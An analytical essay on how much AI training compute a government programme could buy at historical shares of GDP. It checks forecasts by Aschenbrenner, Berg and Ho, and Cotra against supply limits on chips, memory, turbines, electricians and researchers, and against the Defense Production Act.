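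The British railways are the best of these comparisons. Spending on them averaged about 4 percent of GDP a year, close to the peak for American railroad construction, so they support a figure of 3 percent. The Chinese figure is a weaker comparison because it covers everything a country builds, including housing, as is wartime borrowing, which paid for soldiers and ammunition as well as equipment. None of the precedents supports the $8 trillion he projects for 2030. If all of it were spent in the United States, it would be about a fifth of GDP, more than defense took at the height of the Korean War.

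A year later, his investment figures looked about right. His projection implied about $300 billion for 2025, and by June of that year Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta alone planned to spend about $320 billion, though not all of it on AI. Investment has since exceeded his projection. The five largest spenders forecast $755 billion for 2026, about 50% more than his figure for the whole world.

Training clusters have grown more slowly than he forecast, although more money has gone into them than he forecast. He expected the largest to have about 300,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2025, but the largest that companies had disclosed had between 100,000 and 150,000. He assumed that the largest cluster would grow a little more than threefold each year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at one data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is equivalent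 to growing 2.3-fold each year. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data center project, had 0.3 GW running in April 2026 and should exceed 9 GW by 2029, but that total is spread over several sites.

### Epoch AI's calculation

Berg and Ho made the most explicit conversion from a GDP share to training compute. They put the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent at $122 billion a year in the economy of 2025 and NASA's 0.8 percent at $244 billion, and used the larger sum. Their formula is:

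training compute = hardware share × yearly budget × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × price-performance × training time × utilization × precision gain

| Step | Factor | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | 0.8% of GDP | $244 billion |
| Part spent on hardware | 0.8 | $195 billion |
| Three years of purchases, in first-year value | 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 | $779 billion |
| Price-performance | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
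| Training time | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Utilization | 0.4 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Precision gain | 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The factor of 1.3 is the yearly gain in price-performance, so a dollar spent in the third year buys 1.69 times as much computing power as a dollar spent in the first. Utilization is the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into useful arithmetic. The precision gain comes from training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which lets the same chip do about twice as many operations a second.

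Most of these values are reasonable. The price-performance figure implies a cost of about $45,000 for an H100 with its share of other hardware, or $56,000 with the remaining costs added, compared with Aschenbrenner's rough estimate of $50,000. The hardware share is probably a little high. Epoch AI later estimated that computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of every $44 billion spent on a data center, or 68 percent rather than 80. Using 68 percent would lower the result to about 1.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

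The date is less plausible. Berg and Ho wrote in July 2025 that such a training run could happen by the end of 2027, but three years of purchases starting that month would finish in mid-2028, and the training would take another 100 days.

They also estimated a total from Nvidia's sales. They started with the $99 billion of AI hardware already in the United States and projected that American buyers would add about $230 billion a year. That would come to about 27 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 17 million from the GDP calculation. They wrote that 27 million could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, but with their own 40 percent utilization and the gain from 8-bit numbers, the result is closer to 1.85 × 10²⁹. Reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would take about 65 percent utilization. The lower figure fits their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹, roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4.

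The sales method adds up the chips that private companies were likely to buy anyway and assumes that one project gets to use nearly all of them. It does not include additional purchases by the government. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling the country's chips, with no extra money, would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, or about a year of normal growth. They left out the effect of extra demand on chip prices.

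### Testing the power figure

Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, slightly more than New York City's average demand. Based on a mistake, they concluded that electricity would not hold the project back, because companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027.

Berg and Ho started from a server with eight H100s, which draws up to 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Adding 10 percent for cooling and other overhead brings this to about 1,400 watts. At that rate, 27 million chips would draw 38 GW. Newer chips do more work per watt, which roughly halves the total to 18.5 GW. They then multiplied by the 40 percent utilization rate to get 7.4 GW.

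That last step treats a chip working at 40 percent of its rated speed as if it drew 40 percent of its power. In training, much of the lost speed comes from waiting for data from memory or other chips, and the memory, the network and most of the chip stay powered during the wait. A chip training at 40 percent utilization therefore draws close to full power. Aschenbrenner also cites about 1,400 watts for an H100 in a data center and does not reduce that figure for utilization.

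Some reduction may be fair, but not one this large. In a later cost model, Epoch AI assumed that an AI data center's computers draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average. Applying that to the 18.5 GW gives about 13 GW, still well above 7.4 GW. The 71 percent is also an average for data centers in general, and the power supply has to meet a training run's peak demand.

Construction costs provide a separate check. Three years of spending at $244 billion a year comes to $732 billion, which would buy 17.9 GW at Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the manufacturer Foxconn expects data centers with Nvidia's next generation of chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt. At $47 billion, the same money would buy 15.6 GW. If it bought only 7.4 GW, each gigawatt would cost $99 billion,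 more than twice either estimate.

The match between 18.5 and 17.9 GW is partly luck, because the $732 billion goes with the GDP calculation's 17 million H100-equivalents, which would need about 12 GW at the same efficiency. Keeping the 40 percent factor would bring that below 5 GW, which is even harder to reconcile with the cost of building data centers.

About 18 GW is twice the new gas capacity that Berg and Ho were counting on, and far more than a single site is likely to have soon. In an earlier study of scaling, Epoch AI used projects then under discussion to forecast campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and 2 to 45 GW for training spread across several regions. At Berg and Ho's price of about $8 billion for 7.4 GW, plants generating 18.5 GW would cost about $20 billion, less than 3 percent of the budget. But Berg and Ho also cite a finding that plants larger than 3 GW have usually taken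 about five years to build. A project on this scale would probably have to train at many sites at once or wait until after 2027.

### Limits on a year and limits on a run

The table compares the main assumptions with what companies have spent or plan to spend.

| Forecast | What it covers | Amount | Spending so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levin and Maas | One state program, per year | 0.4% of GDP | Passed by private companies |
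| Berg and Ho | One state program, per year | 0.8% of GDP | Passed by private companies |
| Aschenbrenner | World AI investment in 2026 | $500 billion | Passed |
| Superforecasters | Largest training run in 2024 | $35 million | Passed by 2023 |
| Cotra | Largest training run ever | 1% of GDP | Not reached |

The five largest spenders' investment for 2025 and 2026 totals more than $1.1 trillion, already well above the $732 billion that Berg and Ho allowed for three years. But no government is known to have spent 0.4 percent of GDP on AI in a year, so the historical shares could still prove accurate for states.

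Spending on single training runs is much smaller. The largest known run when Berg and Ho wrote was xAI's Grok 3, at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At their prices, and assuming the chips last four years, the run used up roughly $360 million worth of hardware, or about 0.001 percent of GDP. This was already more than the superforecasters' figures implied for 2050. In 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected runs costing up to $10 billion within two years. A $10 billion run would cost about 0.03 percent of GDP.

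The cost of a training run also depends on whether one counts renting the chips or building the cluster. Aschenbrenner noted that people often cited $100 million for GPT-4, which is about what it would have cost to rent the chips for the training period, while the cluster cost about $500 million to build. He thought the cost of building was more relevant, because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months. Cotra based her estimates on rental prices.

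If spending is measured by rent, Cotra's cap of 1 percent of GDP allows a much larger project than it seems to. A run of 100 days uses up about 7 percent of a chip's four-year life. To use $320 billion worth of computing in that time, a project would need data centers that cost about $4.7 trillion, or 15 percent of a year's GDP. Berg and Ho's national project, with $732 billion of equipment, would use only about $50 billion worth in its 100 days, or 0.16 percent of GDP.

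## Why more money does not buy proportionally more compute

Berg and Ho's estimate leaves out the potentially large effect of a national project's own demand on prices. When sellers cannot quickly increase supply, part of any extra spending buys more units and the rest goes toward a higher price for every unit.

The split depends on the supply elasticity, e, which is the percentage rise in quantity supplied when the price rises by 1 percent. If e is constant, the quantity supplied is Q = A × P^e, where P is the price and A is a constant. Spending, S, is price times quantity:

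S = P × Q = A × P^(1+e)

Multiplying spending by s therefore multiplies the price by s^(1/(1+e)) and the quantity by s^(e/(1+e)). The table gives the results when spending rises tenfold.

| Supply elasticity | Quantity multiplied by | Price multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited supply at today's price | 10 | 1 |

The formula applies to total spending by all buyers, not to one buyer's budget. Suppose a state program grows from $10 billion to $100 billion a year while the five largest AI companies spend $755 billion. Total spending rises by only 12 percent. Even at an elasticity of 0.5, prices rise by about 8 percent, and the program gets more than nine times as much compute. The program would face the full price increase only if it were large compared with the whole market.

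### Why supply responds slowly

Within a year, a manufacturer can add shifts, waste fewer chips or divert output from other customers, but it cannot finish a new factory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and did not start volume production there until late 2024. The elasticity is therefore low at first and rises over several years, as new factories open and more people train for the work.

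Extra spending speeds up some parts of a data center project more than others. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be very fast for a similar project. Connecting a site to the grid is harder to rush. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that securing grid capacity, transmission access and permits can take several years.

Prices also rise much less when demand grows slowly than when it jumps suddenly. The five companies' investment almost quintupled between 2022 and 2026, yet for most of that time a dollar bought more computing power each year, because chip designs improved and suppliers had time to expand. A state program that announced its purchases years ahead would face a higher elasticity than one that tried to buy everything at once.

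### Memory chips

Memory is the clearest recent case of spending growing faster than supply. AI servers use large amounts of DRAM, the working memory also used in phones and laptops. The research firm Counterpoint put DRAM revenue at nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369 percent more than a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. The contract price of one common DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

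The 369 percent rise in DRAM revenue is growth over a year, while the 4 percent rise in shipments often quoted beside it is growth over one quarter (钛媒体, *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%*, 2026). Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports, using figures from the research firm TrendForce, that revenue rose by 24.5 percent over that same quarter. If shipments rose by 4 percent, the average price rose by about 20 percent, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.2. At that elasticity, spending ten times as much would buy only about 1.5 times as much memory. The true elasticity may be even lower, because some of the additional output probably came from expansions that manufacturers had planned before prices rose.

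In the first quarter, the extra money spent on DRAM probably bought very little additional memory. DRAM revenue rose 81 percent while contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 93 to 98 percent, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026).

The memory shortage will take some time to ease. Counterpoint expects the main new memory factories to open only in 2028, and one of its analysts said customers were now competing to secure supply instead of haggling over price, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

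One scarce input can hold back everything else in a data center. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (August 2026) forecast that memory and storage chips would take 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while total spending rose by 50 percent. For every $100 the companies spend in 2026, $47 would go to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, but memory would take $102, leaving $48 for the rest. This is one firm's forecast, made before AI shares fell that autumn, but it illustrates how a large rise in investment could add little computing power.

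If a data center needs its inputs in fixed proportions, the elasticity of the whole depends on each input's share of the cost, w, and its own elasticity:

1/e = w₁/e₁ + w₂/e₂

If memory is 47 percent of the cost and has an elasticity of 0.2, and everything else has an elasticity of 3, the combined elasticity is about 0.4, much closer to memory's than to that of the other inputs. This is probably somewhat too low for AI, because AI companies can outbid phone and laptop makers for existing memory, though only until they have most of it.

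### Processors and packaging

The processors depend heavily on TSMC, which makes them on the silicon wafers used for the most advanced chips and does much of the advanced packaging that joins them to stacks of memory. In 2024 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that the company was more than doubling its packaging capacity that year but expected supply to stay tight through 2025.

Packaging lines are quicker to build than wafer factories, so a shortage of packaging should ease sooner. But a program needs wafers, packaging and memory together, so ending one shortage may leave it limited by another. A government that paid for packaging lines without securing wafers would have little to package.

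### Turbines and transformers

The queue for gas turbines is very long. GE Vernova (2026), one of the main manufacturers, told investors that it had 116 GW under contract in mid-2026, almost six years of output at its current rate of 20 GW a year. It expected that by the end of 2026 it would be mostly sold out through 2030. Orders in the first half of 2026 cost over 20 percent more than those in the last quarter of 2025.

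The company's plans also show how supply responds over time. In October 2025 its chief executive, Scott Strazik, did not yet see a reason to expand beyond 20 GW a year, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. By July 2026 he was planning for 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If a 20 percent rise in price leads to a 50 percent rise in output over four years, the price elasticity of supply is about 2, compared with almost zero in the first year. This estimate is rough because prices had been rising before late 2025, which would lower it, and part of the 20 percent reflects a shift toward turbines that cost more per kilowatt, which would raise it.

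Waiting for turbines can cost more than buying them. In late 2025 an analyst put the price of American turbine orders at $2,500 a kilowatt, or $2.5 billion for a gigawatt. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, the computing hardware in a one-gigawatt campus costs about $28 billion. If that hardware is written off over four years, a year spent idle waiting for power loses about $7 billion of its value, almost three times the price of the turbines. A program in a hurry could therefore sensibly pay double for an earlier place in the queue, but so could the private companies ahead of it.

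Transformers, which raise or lower voltage between a power plant and its users, are also scarce. The engineering magazine ENR reported in April 2026 that federal officials said shortages and long lead times were limiting grid expansion. GE Vernova's backlog of grid equipment, including transformers, grew 69 percent in a year to $41 billion. Imports help a little, and in the first half of 2026 the company took $800 million of American transformer orders that its factories around the world will fill.

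### Electricians and researchers

An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so in the short run a data center developer that needs more electricians mostly hires them away from other building sites. It can also pay for overtime or bring in workers from other regions.

Experienced AI researchers are even harder to find. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A secret state project would have fewer researchers to hire from than companies do, because many in the United States are foreign citizens who could not easily get security clearances.

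*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee 1998) is the best-known study of how government money affects researchers' pay. Most research spending is salaries, and the number of trained scientists changes slowly, so some of any increase in federal funding should go to higher pay instead of more research. Goolsbee used wage data from a national household survey and found that federal research spending raised scientific pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defense.

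Postrel reported in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defense, did not get the same pay increases. General growth in engineers' pay is therefore less likely to explain the result.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If so, each dollar buys only 67 to 77 cents' worth of the research policymakers expect. Companies that get no federal money also have to pay their scientists more, so they do less research.

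His figures don't apply directly to a whole AI program, because most of an AI budget goes to chips and buildings and much less goes to salaries. They are more relevant to research, where a government might double its payroll without doubling the number of good researchers. The economist Paul Romer argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2001) that the United States had subsidized the demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train more of them. Training more scientists would eventually help an AI program, but too slowly for one that has to finish in three years.

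### Displacement

When a state program displaces private purchases, its own compute rises by more than the country's does.

Suppose a government spends 0.4 percent of GDP, or $127 billion a year, in a market where companies spend $755 billion. If the companies keep their dollar budgets fixed, total spending rises by 17 percent. The table shows the state's gain and the companies' loss as percentages of the quantity the companies bought before the program began.

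| Supply elasticity | State gains | Companies lose | Part of the state's compute taken from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 9.8% | 65% |
| 1 | 15.6% | 7.5% | 48% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 3.8% | 24% |

The state gets almost the same amount of compute in every row, and the elasticity mainly determines how much of it is taken from companies. For a program that is small compared with the market, that share is about 1/(1+e), where e is the elasticity. This may not matter to a government that only wants a large computer of its own, but it should matter a good deal to one that wants the country to stay ahead of a rival, because at an elasticity of 0.5 its $127 billion raises the combined total of state and company compute by only about 5 percent.

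Companies may not keep their budgets fixed. If higher prices make some projects unprofitable, they will spend less and displacement will be greater. But in 2026, North American cloud companies signed long-term memory contracts and then ordered still more as prices climbed.

Much of the loss fell on people outside AI. TechRadar reports that phone and PC shipments dropped by about 20 percent as memory became expensive. Samsung's own phone and network division made an operating loss. The same could happen with turbines, since data centers account for only about a fifth of the capacity GE Vernova has under contract. National AI compute could therefore rise by more than the table suggests, with electric utilities and phone buyers bearing more of the cost.

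### Bargaining and price control

High profits give a government room to push prices down. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75 percent in its 2025 fiscal year, so a chip that sold for $40,000 cost roughly $10,000 to make. If the state paid $20,000 per chip, the same budget would buy twice as many. Memory makers also have room to lower prices. Samsung reported a record operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

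Large private buyers already negotiate price ceilings on memory. According to Evertiq, long-term agreements with such ceilings now cover nearly half of the memory customers buy, by volume, and TrendForce gave this as one reason price increases were slowing. A government could demand similar terms in return for a multi-year commitment.

In World War II the United States went much further. Congress gave the government broad power to control prices in January 1942, and that April it let the military departments renegotiate signed contracts and take back profits they judged excessive. Renegotiation recovered roughly $10 billion, though the Treasury would have collected much of that in taxes anyway. The threat of renegotiation also encouraged companies to quote lower prices.

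These methods worked partly because the government was the main customer and most of its suppliers were American. An AI program would be one buyer among several, and TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix are foreign companies that could sell elsewhere. The US government would have far more power over Nvidia, but Nvidia buys its wafers from TSMC.

A lower price also doesn't create any chips. If the state pays half price for a fixed supply, its own share grows and Nvidia's shareholders and other customers lose. That may be enough for a single program, but over several years it could harm the country as a whole, because manufacturers build more factories in response to high prices.

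### Guaranteed orders

A government can raise the elasticity of supply by removing some of the risk of expanding. Manufacturers hesitate to build factories because demand may have fallen by the time they open. A guaranteed order removes that risk, and private customers already offer something similar. GE Vernova (2026) reported at an investor conference that customers have often paid 20 to 25 percent of a turbine's contract price to reserve a place in the queue. The company says that customers' down payments are funding its expansion to 30 GW a year.

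The state has an advantage here, since it can promise to buy even if the commercial market collapses. After the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026, such a promise was probably worth more to suppliers than in the summer. The government would bear the risk instead of the suppliers, and could end up owning equipment that nobody wants.

Faster permits also increase supply, and they cost the budget very little. Congress has approved a bill to cut red tape for power and infrastructure projects (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*, published December 1). The bill should most help projects that have money and equipment but no permission to build, and do much less for those waiting for a turbine.

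### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, a few months into the Korean War. Titles I and III matter most for an AI program. Title I is the basis for priority ratings such as DX and lets the government allocate scarce materials. Title III lets the government pay for new capacity through grants, loans and purchase commitments, as the law firm Pillsbury explains.

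The Trump administration has used both Title I and Title III of the Defense Production Act for energy. In March 2026 an executive order gave the Department of Energy Title I authority to allocate contracts for energy needs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. On April 20 the president issued five orders that opened the way for Title III support in five areas, including coal, oil and natural gas. One of them, *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (Federal Register, 2026), covers grid equipment and its supply chain. But the government had not invoked the act for a national AI project by late May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a review of how Aschenbrenner's forecasts have fared.

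Title I of the Defense Production Act only changes the order of the queue. If the government moved an AI campus to the front of the queue for turbines, the campus would get power years earlier, but another customer, most likely an electric utility, would wait longer. An urgent program can gain more from priority than from any amount of money, as the Manhattan Project did. But a priority rating gives less advantage as the government applies it to more orders.

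The act is also weaker than Berg and Ho assumed when they suggested using it to requisition power. It originally allowed the president to requisition property and control prices and wages, but Congress let those powers lapse in 1953. A president who wanted the full set of wartime controls would need new legislation.

Title III can raise supply, but only if officials choose projects for that purpose. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October that money under the act was going to projects with Republican backing, most recently a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to subsidize industries they favor. An AI program using the same powers would attract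 the same lobbying, and some of its money would probably go to suppliers that were not the bottleneck.

### From hardware to a training run

Even at steady prices, much of an AI budget goes to things other than processors. Buildings and power account for a third of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus cost, and some of the hardware money pays for networking, storage and control equipment.

Most of the computing power then goes to work other than the final training run. Companies use a large part of it to serve customers. A state program might have no customers, but it would still need experiments to find out which designs are worth training at full scale. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, most of it on research, mainly experiments rather than the final training of released models. Cotra's assumption that a project costs five times as much as its final run is consistent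 with this. Cotra priced training at rental rates, which already include the building and its power, so taking a third off the budget for buildings and then dividing by five would count the buildings twice.

These deductions reduce the compute that any budget buys, but they don't by themselves make a large budget less efficient than a small one. If a third of any budget goes on buildings, doubling the budget still doubles what is left for hardware. Rising prices, however, take a larger share of the money as total spending grows.

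Because chips lose value quickly, a program that buys them before it has the power to run them pays for computing time it can't use. If it waits for the power, it gets better chips for its money but starts later.

Developers also need time to learn how to train at a larger scale. Berg and Ho note that a big increase usually involves scaling experiments and "derisking runs", smaller trials meant to find problems before the main run. They suggest that this may be partly why training GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, took longer and needed more human effort than expected. Their project would raise training compute about 500-fold in two and a half years. A larger budget could pay for several trials at once, but it does little to shorten the wait when each trial depends on the results of the one before.

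## What each spending level would buy in training compute

A state AI program funded at 0.4 percent of GDP, the Manhattan Project's peak share, would have about $132 billion a year in late 2026. At current prices, that pays for 3.2 gigawatts (GW) of data centers. If the program used every chip in them for 100 days, it could complete a training run of about 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 1,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

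The table does the same calculation for larger shares. Each row covers one year's spending and assumes that prices stay where they are.

| Share of GDP | Past case | Spending ($bn a year) | Capacity (GW) | Chips (million H100-equivalents) | 100-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Manhattan Project, 1944 | 132 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 0.8% | All of NASA, 1966 | 264 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 4.7 × 10²⁸ |
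| 1.6% | Construction and upkeep of all roads, 1956–68 | 528 | 13 | 14 | 9.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 3.6% | Projected private AI build-out, 2025–32 | 1,188 | 29 | 31 | 2.1 × 10²⁹ |
| 10% | Early Cold War defense | 3,300 | 80 | 85 | 5.9 × 10²⁹ |
| 40% | World War II defense | 13,200 | 322 | 339 | 2.3 × 10³⁰ |

The interstate highways alone belong in the top row. Cold War spending on nuclear weapons, at 2.0 to 2.3 percent of GDP, falls between the third and fourth rows and would pay for 16 to 19 GW a year.

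### From GDP to FLOP

The dollar column uses a GDP of $33 trillion. The Republican members of Congress's Joint Economic Committee put GDP at an annual rate of $32.56 trillion in the second quarter of 2026 (JEC Republicans, 2026). In the third quarter it grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent before adjusting for inflation, to $33.06 trillion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). GDP for the whole fiscal year was slightly lower, so 0.4 percent of GDP is $132 billion in the table but $127 billion using the fiscal-year figure.

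The capacity column divides the dollars by Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt, which leaves out staff, electricity bills and security.

A gigawatt of his campuses holds about 421,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or 1.05 million H100-equivalents. Each H100-equivalent costs about $39,000, including the building. OpenAI's fleet drew 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 and had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's estimate, or 0.9 million per gigawatt. Two years earlier, the ratio was only about 0.5 million. Since newer chips do more work per watt, 1.05 million per gigawatt is reasonable for a new campus.

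The last column follows Berg and Ho in assuming 8-bit numbers, 40 percent utilization and a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and it assumes that every chip works on the run. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so each H100-equivalent contributes about 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP:

2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million = 6.9 × 10²¹

These assumptions are probably somewhat generous. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. He expected Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, to more than double that rate by the end of 2026, which would give it at least 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days. Colossus 2 now has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the method used for the table gives it 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about three times as much. Lee's figure is a minimum, so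 the gap may be smaller. Using 16-bit numbers would also halve the larger estimate.

Private companies are already building on the scale of the top row. Colossus 2 is the largest known AI data center, but Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That campus would have more computing power than a year of spending at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would buy today. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026.

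### Where chips and power run out

World output of AI chips is the first physical limit a growing program would reach. Chip companies sold about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and the computing power they sell each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, they will sell about 29 million in 2026. Epoch AI expected worldwide AI investment to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, which would buy a similar number, about 26 million at $39,000 each.

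Electricity is easier to compare, because American power plants generate roughly 500 GW on average.

| Share of GDP | Chips as share of 2026 world output | Power as share of average US generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 0.8% | 23% | 1.3% |
| 1.6% | 46% | 2.6% |
| 3.6% | 104% | 6% |
| 10% | 290% | 16% |
| 40% | 1,160% | 64% |

Money stops being the main limit somewhere between 1.6 and 3.6 percent of GDP. At 1.6 percent, the program would need almost half of the world's AI chip output, and could get it only by outbidding companies that have already ordered most of the chips. At 3.6 percent, it would need slightly more than the entire output. The estimate of chip output could easily be off by a quarter in either direction, but that would not move the limit far. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates an uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

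These limits loosen with time. If chip output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, annual output would reach 85 million H100-equivalents in a little over a year and 339 million in less than three. However, growth has already slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, and suppliers are expanding because they expect private demand to keep rising.

A program at 0.4 or 0.8 percent of GDP could get enough electricity, but it would have to build its data centers where power was available. At 0.4 percent, each year's new data centers would need 3.2 GW, several times what the largest existing site draws, so the program would probably have to train across several sites. At 3.6 percent, they would need 29 GW, more than the 20 GW of gas turbines that GE Vernova makes in a year for all its customers.

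The buildout in the 10 percent row is out of reach for a single year on either measure. It would add 80 GW of data centers, when all those operating in the United States in early 2026 totaled about 50 GW, according to an estimate Van Nieuwerburgh cites. At 40 percent, the data centers built in one year would use about 1.8 times as much electricity as all American homes. Even if manufacturers could make enough chips, the government would have to shut down much of the rest of the economy to power the data centers.

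### Adding to private spending or taking it over

The next table accounts for how the program's own purchases would raise prices in a market of about $1 trillion a year. It assumes a supply elasticity of 1, a middle value for a period of a year or two.

In the "adds" columns, companies keep their budgets fixed and the state spends its money on top. In the "takes over" columns, the state also controls everything the five largest owners buy, while they still pay for it. Those five owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the table attributes $710 billion of the $1 trillion to them.

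| Share of GDP | Rise in price | State adds (GW) | State adds (FLOP) | State takes over (GW) | State takes over (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6% | 3.0 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 19 | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
| 0.8% | 12% | 5.7 | 4.2 × 10²⁸ | 21 | 1.5 × 10²⁹ |
| 1.6% | 24% | 10 | 7.6 × 10²⁸ | 24 | 1.8 × 10²⁹ |
| 3.6% | 48% | 20 | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 31 | 2.3 × 10²⁹ |
| 10% | 107% | 39 | 2.8 × 10²⁹ | 47 | 3.4 × 10²⁹ |
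| 40% | 277% | 85 | 6.2 × 10²⁹ | 90 | 6.6 × 10²⁹ |

Rising prices barely affect the top row, but they cut the compute bought with 40 percent of GDP by almost three-quarters. Spending 100 times as much buys only 28 times as much compute. Even that is too optimistic for one year, because world output would have to almost quadruple.

A small program would gain more compute by taking control of private companies' purchases than by greatly increasing its budget. A program that took control while spending 0.4 percent of GDP would get 19 GW a year, about the same as a program with nine times the budget that left the companies alone. A forecast based only on the state's budget could therefore be wrong about its compute by a factor of six.

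The takeover columns describe an extreme case, because companies would be unlikely to keep investing $710 billion a year in data centers that the government used. Funding that investment itself would cost the state another 2.2 percent of GDP.

A takeover could also start with existing chips. The world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and will have bought about 49 million by the end of 2026. If the five companies still own 71 percent then, they will have about 35 million, enough for a 100-day run of 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is more than the state could buy in a year with 3.6 percent of GDP, and it would be available much sooner.

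### Spending steps as years of growth

The compute used in the largest training runs grows so fast that even a big difference in spending is equivalent to only a short period of growth. In figures updated in November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this compute had grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* had put the growth at four to five times a year.

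At fivefold growth per year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The table shows how long this trend takes to match the increase in compute from each step in spending, first at current prices and then with the price effect of a program that adds to private spending.

| Step in share of GDP | Rise in spending | Growth at current prices | Growth with price effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% to 0.8% | 2 times | 5 months | 5 months |
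| 0.8% to 1.6% | 2 times | 5 months | 4 months |
| 1.6% to 3.6% | 2.25 times | 6 months | 5 months |
| 3.6% to 10% | 2.8 times | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10% to 40% | 4 times | 10 months | 6 months |
| 0.4% to 40% | 100 times | 2.9 years | 2.1 years |

Going from Manhattan Project to World War II spending levels would increase training compute by as much as about three years of growth at fivefold a year, or two years if prices rise. Using the ends of the growth rate's confidence interval changes the three-year estimate to between 2.6 and 3.3 years. Sources disagree on whether Apollo cost 0.4 or 0.8 percent of GDP, a difference equivalent to about five months of growth.

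The fivefold rate is less certain for the latest models than the interval suggests, because companies have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025. The largest known run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. xAI released that model in July 2025. If the trend has continued from there, the largest run will reach the top row's 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP around the end of 2027 and the 40 percent row's figure in late 2030.

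Growth will probably slow before then, because part of it has come from longer training runs, whose length has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI found that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expected the largest to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and a hundredfold increase would take 3.6 years.

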